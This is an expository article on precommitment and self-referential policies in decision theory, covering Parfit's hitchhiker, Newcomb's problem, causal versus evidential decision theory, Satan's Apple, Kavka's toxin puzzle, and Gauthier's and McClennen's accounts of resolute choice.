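# Precommitment to a self-referential policy: how it works in decision theory and when it fails

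## What it means to commit to a policy that refers to yourself

Precommitment is a step taken now that fixes, or makes much more likely, what one will do later. Economists, game theorists and philosophers study it because an agent can sometimes do better by settling an action in advance, even when that action will look like a mistake once the time comes. The standard illustration comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose singing draws sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and keep rowing, and he orders them not to release him until the ship has passed the island. As the essay *Precommitments* observes, this lets him both hear the song and get home, two rewards that would otherwise exclude each other.

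The ropes that tie Ulysses to the mast hold him whatever he later thinks of them, and whether or not anyone else knows about them. Other commitments refer to the person who makes them, and work only through what that person later chooses or what others can tell about those choices.

### Paying the driver

The best-known example is Parfit's hitchhiker, from *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984). A motorist's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. The only other driver around would take him home for a large reward, payable on arrival. But the motorist never knowingly does what will be worse for himself, and he cannot lie convincingly. He knows he would gain nothing by paying once he was home, and the other driver can tell that he wouldn't pay, so he spends the night in the desert.

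Parfit gave no figures. In later versions, the hitchhiker risks death rather than a bad night, and the special skill moves to the driver, who is an expert at reading faces. The fare is $1,000 and, in Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the hitchhiker values their life at $1,000,000. Suppose the driver reads intentions perfectly. A hitchhiker who will pay gets the ride and ends up with $999,000, while one who will not pay gets nothing. But once the hitchhiker is at a cash machine in the city, paying leaves $999,000 and walking away leaves $1,000,000. A policy of paying therefore leaves the hitchhiker better off, even though the act of paying loses $1,000 once the ride is over.

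An act is one of the options open to an agent at a given moment, and a policy is a rule that assigns an act to every situation the agent might face. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) defines a decision problem as the agent's current degrees of belief, its utilities (numbers for how much it values each possibility) and the acts available to it. A policy, which Meacham calls a "comprehensive strategy", is a function that maps every decision problem to one of its available acts. A decision tree links these problems together. It starts from a single point, each branching point holds a decision problem, and each act is an arrow leading on from there. The hitchhiker's tree has an endpoint worth 1,000,000, where the hitchhiker reaches the city and keeps the money. No policy leads to that endpoint, because the driver turns back anyone whose policy includes keeping the money, but a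 hitchhiker who looks only at the final branching point sees it one step away.

Parfit thought the hitchhiker could not simply decide, in the desert, to pay. Someone who knows that they never do what is worse for them knows that they will not pay, and nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do. Anyone who can make the decision must already have stopped being purely self-interested.

This problem is called dynamic inconsistency, which means that the plan that is best beforehand is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. It can arise because preferences change, as when the Sirens' song changes what Ulysses wants. It can also arise when preferences stay the same. The hitchhiker wants the same things in the city as in the desert, and only the position in the decision tree has changed, because the driver has already made the judgement that the policy influenced.

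### Newcomb's problem and the two main theories

Decision theorists compare acts by their expected utility, an average over an act's possible outcomes in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S)

Here A is the act, S runs over the possible states of the world, and U is the utility of doing A in state S. Much of the modern dispute concerns the term "P(S if A)". The dispute came into the open with a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which Nozick (1969) introduced to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A very reliable predictor has already forecast whether you will take only an opaque box or also take a transparent box containing $1,000. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

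| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the highest expected utility, where P(S if A) is the ordinary conditional probability of the state given the act. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000, so the evidential theorist takes one.

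Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Nothing you do now can change what is in the opaque box, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes and gets $1,000 more than they would by taking only the opaque one, whatever the predictor did.

Neither causal nor evidential decision theory, applied act by act, gets the hitchhiker out of the desert. A causal theorist who has reached the city reasons, as Arbital describes it, that no action can now cause a return to the desert, and so keeps the money. An evidential theorist keeps it too. Paying would be excellent evidence of rescue for someone still in doubt, but a person already in the city knows they have been rescued. This is why the hitchhiker problem, more than Newcomb's problem, leads people to evaluate whole policies.

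Defenders of CDT can respond without changing how they evaluate acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they can grant that a rational person should prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box, and still hold that taking one box is irrational when the moment arrives. Parfit had drawn the same distinction using a case in which a robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. Threats no longer move him, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Taking the drug was rational even though the crazed things the man does under its influence are not, a combination Parfit called "rational irrationality".

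David Gauthier rejected the split, arguing that if a disposition is good for you to have, then acting on it is rational too, even when the act leaves you worse off. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replied with an amended version of the robbery. Suppose the robber has watched the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the man's behaviour no longer has to persuade anyone. The man then burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. On Gauthier's view that act is rational, since it comes from an advantageous state of mind, and Parfit found this hard to believe. The reply seriously weakens the general principle, but it is a weaker objection in the case of the hitchhiker, who is sane when paying and is doing the very thing that earned the ride.

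### Two reasons to tie one's own hands

The modern idea has two origins, about a year apart, and they concern different problems.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, used the scene at the mast as an epigraph and argued that a person who makes the best possible plan for spending a fixed stock of wealth will generally not stick to it, even if nothing unexpected happens. Strotz supposed that people give a future pleasure less weight the further off it is, and that the weight depends on its distance from the present, not on the calendar date. For example, someone might count anything today at full value and anything later at half. Offered 10 units of pleasure in ten days or 15 in eleven, this person compares 5 with 7.5 and plans to wait. On the tenth day, the comparison is 10 against 7.5, so the person takes the 10 units instead. Strotz proved that,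 in general, people will keep to their plans only if the weight they give a pleasure t periods away is kᵗ for some constant k, because then the relative importance of any two dates stays the same whenever they compare them.

Everyone else faces what Strotz called an "intertemporal tussle" with themselves and has two sensible ways to respond. One is precommitment, which removes the later options or penalizes them. The other is consistent planning, which means giving up the ideal plan and choosing the best plan one will actually follow. Strotz saw precommitment in Christmas savings clubs with poor returns, and said he took his own nine-month academic salary in twelve instalments despite the lost interest. Economists now use "dynamic inconsistency" more broadly. Shefrin (2025) also applies it to people who plan which risks they will accept tomorrow and then change their minds as events unfold.

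The central claim of economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) is that the power to constrain an adversary "may depend on the power to bind oneself". The essay became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, rather than the book itself.

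In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. Telling the seller that $16,000 is the limit won't persuade them, because the seller knows it is false. So the buyer makes it true with an enforceable bet, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 to a third party if the price goes above $16,000. Buying the house at $16,001 would now cost the buyer $21,001, which is more than it is worth to them. Once the seller sees the bet, they can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Threats work in the same way. Someone who threatens an act of mutual harm never wants to carry it out, but has a reason to become bound to it, since a threat that is believed need never be carried out. Promises also work this way, and Schelling used them to explain why companies value the right to be sued. No company wants a lawsuit, but one that can't be sued will find it hard to borrow.

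Strotz's saver could lock the money away in secret and the commitment would still work. For Schelling's buyer, a secret bet would be worse than useless, because it would leave the buyer unable to pay more but would give the seller no reason to accept less. The hitchhiker is in the same position as the buyer, since a private resolution to pay helps only because the driver can see it.

### How a policy comes to refer to its owner

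"If it rains, stay in" is an ordinary contingent policy. The plan doesn't affect the weather, so the planner can choose the best response to each kind of weather separately. "If the driver takes me to the city, pay" is different because whether the driver stops depends on what the hitchhiker plans to do in the city. A hitchhiker who takes arrival as given, like rain, and chooses the best response to it will plan not to pay, so the driver won't stop.

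A policy is self-referential if its instructions depend on facts about the agent that the policy itself helps determine. The three main forms of such policies differ in which facts those are.

An agent may follow a policy of making whichever choice they would have committed to beforehand, given the chance. Suppose someone who has never thought about Newcomb's problem faces it after the prediction has been made. Under this policy they take one box, because they would have committed to doing so before the prediction. The essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the motive as something like cooperating with one's past self. In what Meacham calls the standard form, a decision rule depends only on the agent's current beliefs, current utilities and available options. This policy departs from the usual theories because it also depends on an earlier state of belief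 and on a commitment the agent never made.

A policy may also refer to its own text, or to its own behaviour as others predict it. The hitchhiker's policy, for example, is to pay the driver who stopped because he could see that the hitchhiker would pay. A computer program can refer to its own text literally, by cooperating with another program if and only if their code matches. Game theorists developed this idea into program equilibrium.

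A policy may also refer to whether the agent will exist in the future, and in how many copies. A person with a lottery ticket might resolve to make a thousand copies of themselves if it wins, hoping that this will make them likely to find themselves a winner. The policy affects how many copies of the person will exist, but it is far from obvious that the hope makes sense.

The same few questions come up in arguments about all of these, and the most basic is whether the commitment binds. Ropes do bind, but the buyer's bet binds less well than it first appears, because the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel it, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000 and leave the third party with nothing. It is unclear what would make a bare resolution binding at all. Meacham notes that "being able to bind oneself" might mean either having an additional option that leads straight to the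 outcome of a chosen plan or having the willpower to see the plan through. It is disputed whether a rational agent can have that sort of willpower and act against its own present preferences because of an earlier resolution. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, surveys various arguments that it can.

Whether a commitment binds is separate from whether others know of it. LessWrong's *Pre-Commitment*, an entry in the online forum's reference pages, discusses both for Newcomb's problem. A commitment binds as long as the person follows through, and it secures the million as long as the predictor can read it. The two conditions coincide when the predictor is perfect, but actual people can be read only partly.

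A self-referential policy may also have no consistent solution. Suppose a hitchhiker's policy on reaching the city is to pay if, and only if, the driver expected no payment. Even a driver who reads faces perfectly cannot predict correctly what this hitchhiker will do, because the hitchhiker will not pay if the driver expects payment and will pay if the driver does not. The policy "if it rains, stay in" cannot have this problem because its condition does not depend on a prediction of what the person will do.

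The last question is whether it was wise to commit at that point, given what one knew. Strotz thought that people do not bind themselves more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and noted that they also pay to keep their options open. Parfit's argument with Gauthier includes a case in which two people who cannot deceive each other share a desert island. One starts threatening to set off a bomb in order to enslave the other, who reasonably responds by becoming disposed to ignore all threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless the other hands over a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational to ignore even this threat, but later revised his view so that people need not act on a disposition known to have made their lives go worse. Parfit replied by supposing that the disposition had already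 saved the threatened person's life once. The disposition would then have made that person's life go better, so even the revised view implies that it is rational to refuse the coconut and die.

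## What an agent gains by being able to bind itself

Ulysses needed to be tied to the mast because he expected the Sirens' song to change what he wanted. An agent whose wants never change can also gain from binding itself. How much it gains depends on whether the ability to bind itself gives it more options or only more resolve to carry out its plans.

Meacham represents the extra options by adding new acts to the decision tree, whereas extra resolve leaves the tree unchanged. Each branching point gets a new act for every policy the agent could follow from there, and that act leads directly to the policy's outcome. The hitchhiker in the desert would then have an act that leads directly to being home and $1,000 poorer, with no later chance to reconsider. The added acts can also be partial, fixing what the agent does in one situation and leaving everything else open.

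Someone who maximizes expected utility at every step gains only from extra options, not from resolve, even if that resolve is perfect. If a plan contains only acts that will maximize expected utility when their time comes, the person would have performed them anyway. If it contains an act that will not, the person can carry out the plan only by ceasing to be a maximizer. The hitchhiker who plans to pay faces this problem at the cash machine. An extra option to commit in advance avoids it, because the hitchhiker then chooses only in the desert, where committing to pay has the highest expected utility. Meacham grants that an iron will could be described as an option of this sort. Resolve would then help, but only by adding to what the agent can choose.

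### Satan's Apple

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, devised a case in which an agent who cannot bind herself ends up with a disastrous outcome without making a mistake at any step. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes in two minutes. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she has to leave the Garden of Eden, but there is no penalty for accepting any finite number.

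In Meacham's version, the first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, and the third an eighth. Eve's utility from each piece equals the fraction of the apple it contains, and expulsion would lower her utility by 10. She believes her answer to one offer neither influences her other answers nor is evidence about them.

When the first piece arrives, Eve considers what she will do about the rest. If she is going to accept infinitely many of them, she will lose Eden whatever she does now, and the piece adds 1/2. If she is going to accept only finitely many, one more piece will not cost her Eden, and again it adds 1/2. So she accepts. The same reasoning applies to the second piece, which adds 1/4, and to every piece after that. She ends up with

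(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) − 10 = 1 − 10 = −9

If Eve had refused every piece, she would have ended at 0, nine units higher. She can work all this out before the first offer, but knowing it doesn't help her.

No single piece makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number. Reasoning about each piece separately, as Eve does, is safe when there are finitely many options. Suppose you own finitely many clothes, and one pair of trousers goes better than any other with whatever else you might wear. Then some outfit is best, and it includes those trousers. Eve has no best selection, because she can improve any finite selection by adding a piece. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that, in infinite cases, rationality does not require someone to take the better option on each separate question. If Eve had to choose her whole selection at once, she could therefore name some large number of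 pieces and do very well.

Binding gives her the same freedom when the pieces come one by one. She can commit herself at the start to taking the first million pieces and no more, which gets her almost the whole apple and keeps her in Eden. A plan she is free to revise doesn't help, because after the millionth piece the next one looks as good as all the others did. The binding must also be extremely reliable. Suppose that after committing herself she still has an independent one in ten million chance of accepting each later piece. Such a small chance of failure would hardly matter in a problem with only a few choices, but over infinitely many offers she will, with probability 1, accept infinitely many pieces.

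To make the result easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with an infinite row of advisors in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece and caring only about Eve. Advisor 37 cannot affect what the others do, so he serves her best by recommending that she take piece 37. An evidential theorist might object that if the advisors think alike, one advisor's refusal is good evidence that the others will refuse. Arntzenius and colleagues reject that reasoning because they are causal theorists, and Meacham rules out the same objection in Eve's case by stipulating that her answers are not evidence about one another.

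The case is unrealistic because nobody receives infinitely many offers. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* calls it a "discontinuity at infinity", in which the value approaches a limit as the choices continue, but the result of making all of them is far worse. But an agent that can't bind itself can also do worse in finite problems.

### The Yankees and the Red Sox

Frank Arntzenius later described a series of ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game, and you have to bet on one of the teams.

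| | Yankees win | Red Sox win | Expected value per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | −$0.70 |

Just before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it or lose it, though not which team will win.

A causal theorist ignores the prediction because it doesn't affect the game, and bets on the Yankees every time. Over ten games, this bettor can expect nine wins and one loss, for a gain of $7. An evidential theorist bets on the Red Sox whatever the predictor says. After hearing "you will win", this bettor compares winning $1 on the Yankees with winning $2 on the Red Sox. After hearing "you will lose", the bettor compares losing $2 on the Yankees with losing $1 on the Red Sox. Over ten games, the evidential theorist can expect one win and nine losses, for a loss of $7.

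Meacham points out that evidential theorists avoid the loss if they can bind themselves before the predictor speaks. At that stage their own calculation gives the figures in the table, so they commit to betting on the Yankees and finish $7 up. Being able to bind themselves is worth $14 to them over the series, and nothing to the causal theorist.

Arntzenius offered the case as a reply to "why ain'cha rich?", the main argument for EDT. The argument is that one-boxing in Newcomb's problem must be rational because people who take one box predictably end up richer than people who take two. If EDT predictably makes people poorer at the ballpark, the same argument also counts against EDT. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, object that the example is subtly incoherent and averages the returns over the wrong set of acts. According to the blog post *Why ain'cha rich?*,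 Ahmed makes a related reply that what is foreseeable depends on the agent's evidence at the time of choice, and that someone who already knows they will win does better to bet on the Red Sox. The post responds that comparing returns this way already assumes EDT. Ahmed's point about evidence doesn't change the value of binding, because before the predictor speaks, evidential theorists applying EDT to the evidence they have then expect to gain $7 from one plan and lose $7 from the other.

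*Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) describes a game that helps show where the gain comes from. A player sees the result of a fair coin toss and says "Up" or "Down". A demon, who cannot see the coin but has accurately predicted the player's strategy, hears the word and guesses how the coin landed. After heads, "Up" earns the player 40 if the demon guesses correctly and 400 if not, while "Down" earns nothing. After tails, "Up" earns 28 if the demon is right and 40 if not, while "Down" earns 44 if the demon is right and nothing if not.

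Everyone says "Up" after heads. After tails, an evidential theorist says "Down" because she expects 44 from it, since the demon will have foreseen her choice and will guess tails. She expects only 34 on average from "Up", because the demon would have foreseen the same word for both results and had to guess blindly. But saying "Down" after tails also lets the demon identify heads when the coin lands that way, so her average over both results is 42. A player who always says "Up" averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127. An evidential theorist who could bind herself before the toss would therefore commit to "Up", giving up 10 units after tails for an even chance of 400 after heads. Some versions of CDT, such as Dmitri Gallow's, favour "Up" after tails anyway, so their followers would not need to bind themselves here.

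Weatherson also discusses a two-step case by Ian Wells in which evidential theorists will pay at the first step to restrict their own choice at the second. Ahmed replied that comparing them with causal theorists is unfair, because the two groups have different evidence about what they will do later. Weatherson answers that the groups also have different evidence in Newcomb's problem, since one-boxers expect the opaque box to be full and two-boxers expect it to be empty. If that difference makes comparisons unfair, the argument from riches fails in Newcomb's problem, the case it was meant for.

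In Newcomb's problem, binding helps causal theorists only if they can do it before the prediction. They will then commit to taking one box, but a later commitment cannot put money in it. Evidential theorists will commit even after the prediction, provided the contents are still unknown. In Gibbard and Harper's version, both boxes are transparent. Evidential theorists who see the contents before they can commit take both boxes, as causal theorists do, and usually get only $1,000. If they can bind themselves before looking, they commit to one box and usually get $1,000,000.

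### Whether the lack of binding is an excuse

In all these cases the agent does badly only when it cannot bind itself. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blamed the agent's limited powers rather than the decision theory. Meacham turned their view into a general rule, the Binding Principle: if a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, that result does not count against the theory. He limited the principle to rules that depend only on an agent's current beliefs, utilities and options, because it would otherwise protect absurd rules, such as one that maximized expected utility for people who can bind themselves and minimized it for everyone else.

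The argument for the principle starts from the fact that people make decisions one at a time. Arntzenius and colleagues think that if each of Eve's choices was rational when she made it, decision theory has no grounds to criticize her. They think an added rule against irrational sequences of rational choices would not motivate her, because she only ever decides about the next piece. In their view, she suffers because she cannot bind herself, and being unable to do so is not a failure of rationality.

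Meacham rejects the principle by comparing it with an earlier defence of CDT. In Death in Damascus, Death will meet a man tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, depending on a highly reliable forecast of where the man will be. The more confident the man becomes that he will go to Aleppo, the more reason CDT gives him to prefer Damascus, and vice versa. In a longer version by Reed Richter, the man starts halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each. Night falls in five hours, and jackals will eat him if he is still outside. If he follows CDT, he walks towards one city until he begins to expect Death there, then turns round, and repeats this until he has only just enough time to reach the nearer city. He knows in advance that he will waste four hours in the desert. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and walk straight there.

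Some defenders of CDT argued that the instability disappears if the man can perform a "mixed act", letting a chance device choose his destination. If he flips a coin whose result Death cannot foresee, he has an even chance of surviving. Meacham answers that this is a different problem, with extra options and a less capable Death, and that a theory's success there doesn't show how it handles the original. Nobody excuses a theory's bad results because an omniscient agent would avoid them. Likewise, if Eve would be fine were she able to bind herself, that only shows that she would be fine in a different situation.

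A more plausible related idea is that "ought" implies "can". If no decision rule could keep Eve in Eden without binding, it would be unfair to hold the result against any particular rule. Meacham accepts this but denies that it helps, because some rules do allow Eve to stop in time. His own "cohesive decision theory" is one such rule, which tells agents to do what they would earlier have wanted to bind themselves to do.

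This shows that Eve could avoid disaster even though she can't bind herself. It is less clear that she was irrational. A rule that stops her at the millionth piece requires her to refuse a piece that, as far as she can tell, would only make her better off, and defenders of the principle will regard that as a defect in the rule.

A stronger reason to doubt the principle is that it excuses too much. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, discusses Maximin, the rule of picking the option with the best worst case. Suppose you face two choices in a row. In the first, you can take 1 unit for certain or a gamble that pays 3 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. In the second, you can take 1 unit for certain or a gamble that pays 3 if it stays dry and nothing if it rains. A follower of Maximin takes the certain unit both times, for a total of 2, although the two gambles together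 would have paid 3 in any weather. This is a standard objection to Maximin. But a follower who could bind at the start would commit to both gambles, since 3 is the best guaranteed total, so the objection would fail under the Binding Principle. Arntzenius and colleagues set aside such sure-loss arguments only where there are infinitely many choices, while the principle also applies where there are finitely many.

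In a later blog post, *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz is "somewhat sympathetic" to the idea that ideally rational agents need a capacity to bind themselves. Schwarz accepts Meacham's comparison with randomizing but draws the opposite conclusion, having argued elsewhere that ideal agents need to be able to randomize too. This goes further than Arntzenius and colleagues, who hold that someone who cannot bind themselves may be perfectly rational. Meacham's practical complaint still applies, because people who lack these capacities need to know what to do.

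Schwarz holds that a bound agent makes no decision when the time comes and just executes the plan, like an automaton. A rational person may therefore take one box without having rationally decided to take it.

### Theories that recommend themselves

One can ask which decision theory a given decision theory would choose, with itself among the options. Brian Skyrms raised this question in 1982, and Meacham makes it precise. For someone with given beliefs and utilities, a decision rule is self-recommending if the policies that describe how its followers behave are among those the rule ranks highest.

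No sensible rule passes from every standpoint. Someone who knows that a coin landed heads, but will forget this before betting on it, would do better by always betting on heads than by following any rule that relies on their later beliefs. Meacham therefore considers only people who expect to learn from evidence in the normal way, keep the same utilities and stick to the rule.

Even then, both main theories fail. With the transparent boxes, EDT ranks taking one box above the policy its own followers adopt, because people who take one box tend to get $1,000,000 and followers of EDT tend to get $1,000. In Satan's Apple, CDT ranks taking the first hundred pieces and then stopping above what its own followers do.

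Both theories pass the test if agents can bind themselves. The evidential theorist commits to taking one box before looking, and Eve commits to taking a finite number of pieces, so neither theory ranks a rival policy above what its own followers do. But limiting the test to agents who can bind themselves assumes the Binding Principle, that failures by agents who cannot do so don't count. Without that principle, Meacham takes those failures as a reason, though not a decisive one, to look for another rule.

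Pettigrew thinks that a theory cannot be correct if it fails the test by forbidding its own use. If it were correct about which options are rationally permissible, it would also be correct that using it is impermissible. Yet it can hardly be irrational to use a correct theory of rationality, at least for an ideal agent who finds the calculations easy. Passing the test shows much less, since a theory that permits every option also permits its own use.

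The argument is convincing as long as a decision theory affects your life only through the options it leads you to choose. Predictors break that condition by rewarding people for how they are disposed to choose. A causal theorist can say that using the correct theory is sometimes irrational because somebody is punishing those who do, just as Parfit thought it could be rational to make oneself irrational. Pettigrew's tests exclude such cases because they assume that the state of the world does not depend on the option chosen. Under that assumption, ordinary expected utility theory recommends itself, while Lara Buchak's risk-sensitive alternative and nearly all the theories designed for imprecise degrees of belief do not.

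Yudkowsky and Soares apply the test to predictors as well. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), they give CDT some credit for recognizing its own flaws, but say that a theory that advises people to abandon it is not a strong candidate for the correct one. They joke that if CDT were correct, you might have to hide decision theory textbooks from your loved ones in case they were persuaded by it and did worse.

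However, an agent using CDT would not bind itself to take one box in every Newcomb problem. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) considers an intelligent system that can bind itself about as thoroughly as possible, by rewriting its own decision procedure. If the system uses CDT to choose the replacement, it will adopt the rule of always doing what would have been best given the causal relations that held at the moment of rewriting. A system that rewrote itself on Tuesday would take one box from a predictor who examined it on Wednesday, but both boxes from one who had finished examining it on Monday.

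## Whether an intention can bind without outside help

A system that rewrites its own decision procedure does not need willpower, because the new procedure determines what it will do. Most people cannot do this, but they can form an intention. Philosophers disagree about whether an intention alone can bind a rational person to an act that will be pointless by the time it is due.

### The toxin puzzle

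Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, isolated the question with a hypothetical offer. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that you fully trust will check whether you do. The money will be in your account hours before the time for drinking, and you can keep it even if you then change your mind.

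The money is harder to earn than it looks. If you plan to intend tonight to drink the toxin and then change your mind in the morning, you don't intend to drink it. At most, you intend to intend to. Your son, a Pentagon strategist, suggests giving yourself a separate reason to drink. You could arrange that if you don't drink, everything you own goes to your least favourite political party, or a hitman kills you. Your daughter, a lawyer, finds that the contract rules out such incentives, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. A promise to yourself would help only if you took pride in never releasing yourself from such promises, and you don't. As midnight approaches, you are left gritting your teeth and muttering "I will drink that toxin".

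The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker wants the fare, but the billionaire in Kavka's toxin puzzle doesn't care whether anyone drinks the toxin. Intending to drink it earns the whole reward, so actually drinking it only makes the person ill.

The puzzle still arises with an imperfect scanner. Wapner (2024) puts the accuracy of current lie detectors at about 70 to 80 per cent. Suppose a detector is right 75 per cent of the time about both honest and dishonest claims. Someone who really intends to drink can then expect $750,000, compared with $250,000 for someone who only says so. A real intention is therefore worth an extra $500,000, less whatever the person would pay to avoid any illness.

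Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out Kavka's argument in seven steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. By tomorrow afternoon you will already have won the money or failed to, whatever you do then.
2. So you will have no good reason to drink the toxin.
3. You will have a substantial reason not to drink it, namely the pain.
4. You know all this tonight.
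5. Nobody can intend to do what they rightly believe they will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do.
6. So you cannot form the intention tonight.
7. So you cannot win the money.

Kavka concluded that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, so our reasons limit what we can intend much as our evidence limits what we can believe. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it. On his view, you therefore can't form the intention at midnight just by telling yourself to drink, as you could if intentions were commands people give themselves.

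A smoker can intend to buy cigarettes tomorrow while thinking it irrational, so step 5 may seem too strong. But the smoker expects some pleasure from the cigarettes, whereas drinking the toxin brings only pain. Most philosophers who think a rational person can win the money reject step 2 rather than step 5, arguing that tonight's intention can itself be a good reason to drink tomorrow. Levy calls this the rationalist solution and thinks it is arguably the most popular among philosophers.

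### Gauthier's test for keeping a commitment

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) begins with a story adapted from Hume. Two farmers would both do better by harvesting together than alone. One farmer's crops ripen first, and he is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect. Once his neighbour has helped him, helping her would only leave him worse off. She is also a good judge of sincerity, so he is in the hitchhiker's position. If he always does what is best for him from the moment of choice onward, he cannot sincerely assure her that he will return her help, so he harvests alone.

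Gauthier concludes that this farmer has misunderstood his own reasons. He argues that if your aim is for your life to go as well as possible, you should deliberate in whatever way best serves that aim. When you judge a way of deliberating, you should count both the acts it leads you to choose and the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance.

According to Gauthier, when the time comes to keep a commitment, you should keep it if you expect your life to go at least as well by doing so as you would have expected if you had never made a commitment of that kind. Otherwise the commitment has proved foolish, and you should do whatever is now best.

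A commitment can pass the test even if a different one would have been better. Suppose you offer $100 for something worth more than that to you, then realize the seller would have taken $50. You should still pay, because the deal leaves you better off than no deal. If you were the kind of buyer who backed out of offers that came to seem too high, nobody would have reason to trust your offers. But if you promise to meet someone tomorrow whatever happens, forgetting that you need the time to prepare for an important interview, the promise fails the test and you may break it.

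In the toxin puzzle, suppose a day's illness is as bad for you as losing $10,000. Intending to drink and then drinking leaves you $990,000 ahead, while never forming the intention leaves you with nothing, so drinking passes the test. Forming the intention and then refusing to drink would leave you with the full million. Gauthier replies that nobody can choose this plan, because you can't sincerely intend to drink while planning not to.

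He supports this with a comparison. He thinks it would be worth spending the night strapped to a couch for a million dollars, with a tube in your mouth and a timed lock set to release the toxin at eight in the morning. If so, it must be better still to decide to drink it and get a night's sleep. Opponents can agree that this would be the easier method if it were possible. But unlike the couch, deciding to drink leaves you a choice in the morning, so the comparison doesn't settle whether you should drink then.

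The test rules out ordinary threats. Suppose two farmers maintain a shared lane, and one threatens to let it fall apart if the other stops helping, although he would rather maintain it alone than lose it. If the other stops anyway, carrying out the threat would leave the first farmer without a lane, whereas he would still have one if he had never made the threat, so he should not carry it out. Because he knows this in advance, he cannot make the threat sincerely. Gauthier admitted that this result was embarrassing, since he had earlier defended nuclear deterrence.

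Levy agrees that it is rational to intend to drink, and that intending and drinking is better than doing neither, but he denies that this makes drinking better than not drinking. Gauthier rates a course of action by comparing its outcome with that of the alternative course. Levy argues that the same standard should apply to the act of drinking, which has a worse outcome than not drinking. A rational course of action can include an irrational act, as in Parfit's story of the man who drugs himself to thwart a robber. Believing that the plan makes the drinking rational would certainly be beneficial, but false beliefs can be beneficial.

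Levy's argument shows that the benefits of the plan don't by themselves make drinking rational. However, he assumes that an act has a standard of its own, apart from the deliberation that leads to it, which Gauthier denies. Gauthier concedes that the act-by-act view is consistent. He claims only that we should prefer an account on which rational deliberation does not defeat its own aim, which is much weaker than proving that people who refuse to drink have made a mistake. His account also has the unattractive consequence that, even if the toxin caused suffering as bad as losing $900,000, it would still be rational to drink it with the million already in the bank. Parfit drew a similar conclusion from Gauthier's original view in the coconut case, that it can be rational to accept a disaster because one could reasonably expect the disposition behind it to be best.

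### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), defended a similar view by comparing the ways in which people move through a decision tree. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, supplies a convenient example by bringing Ulysses up to date. After a long day at the office in Troy, Ulysses wants to go home to Penelope, dinner and a good night's sleep. His route passes his favourite bar, the Sirens, and he expects that when his friends call out to him he will prefer to join them. He could also take a longer route that avoids the bar. Suppose he values the outcomes as follows:

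| Outcome | Value to him at the office | Value to him outside the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Walks past the bar and goes home | 10 | 6 |
| Takes the long way home | 8 | 4 |
| Goes into the bar | 2 | 9 |

A naive chooser adopts the plan that looks best now without asking whether he will follow it. He takes the route past the bar, goes in when his friends call, and gets the outcome he valued at 2 when he left work.

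A sophisticated chooser starts from the last decision and works back. He predicts that he would go into the bar, so he rules out walking past it. His remaining options are the long way home, worth 8, and the bar, worth 2, so he takes the long way.

A resolute chooser takes the route past the bar and keeps walking because he considers his plan settled. He gets the outcome worth 10.

If Ulysses is resolute, he gives up 9 for 6 when he is outside the bar. McClennen argues that resolute choice can still be better for him at both times than the sophisticated alternative. By his preferences at the office, it gives him 10 rather than 8, and by his later preferences, 6 rather than 4. McClennen therefore thinks of the earlier and later selves as having a coordination problem, which they solve by sticking to the plan.

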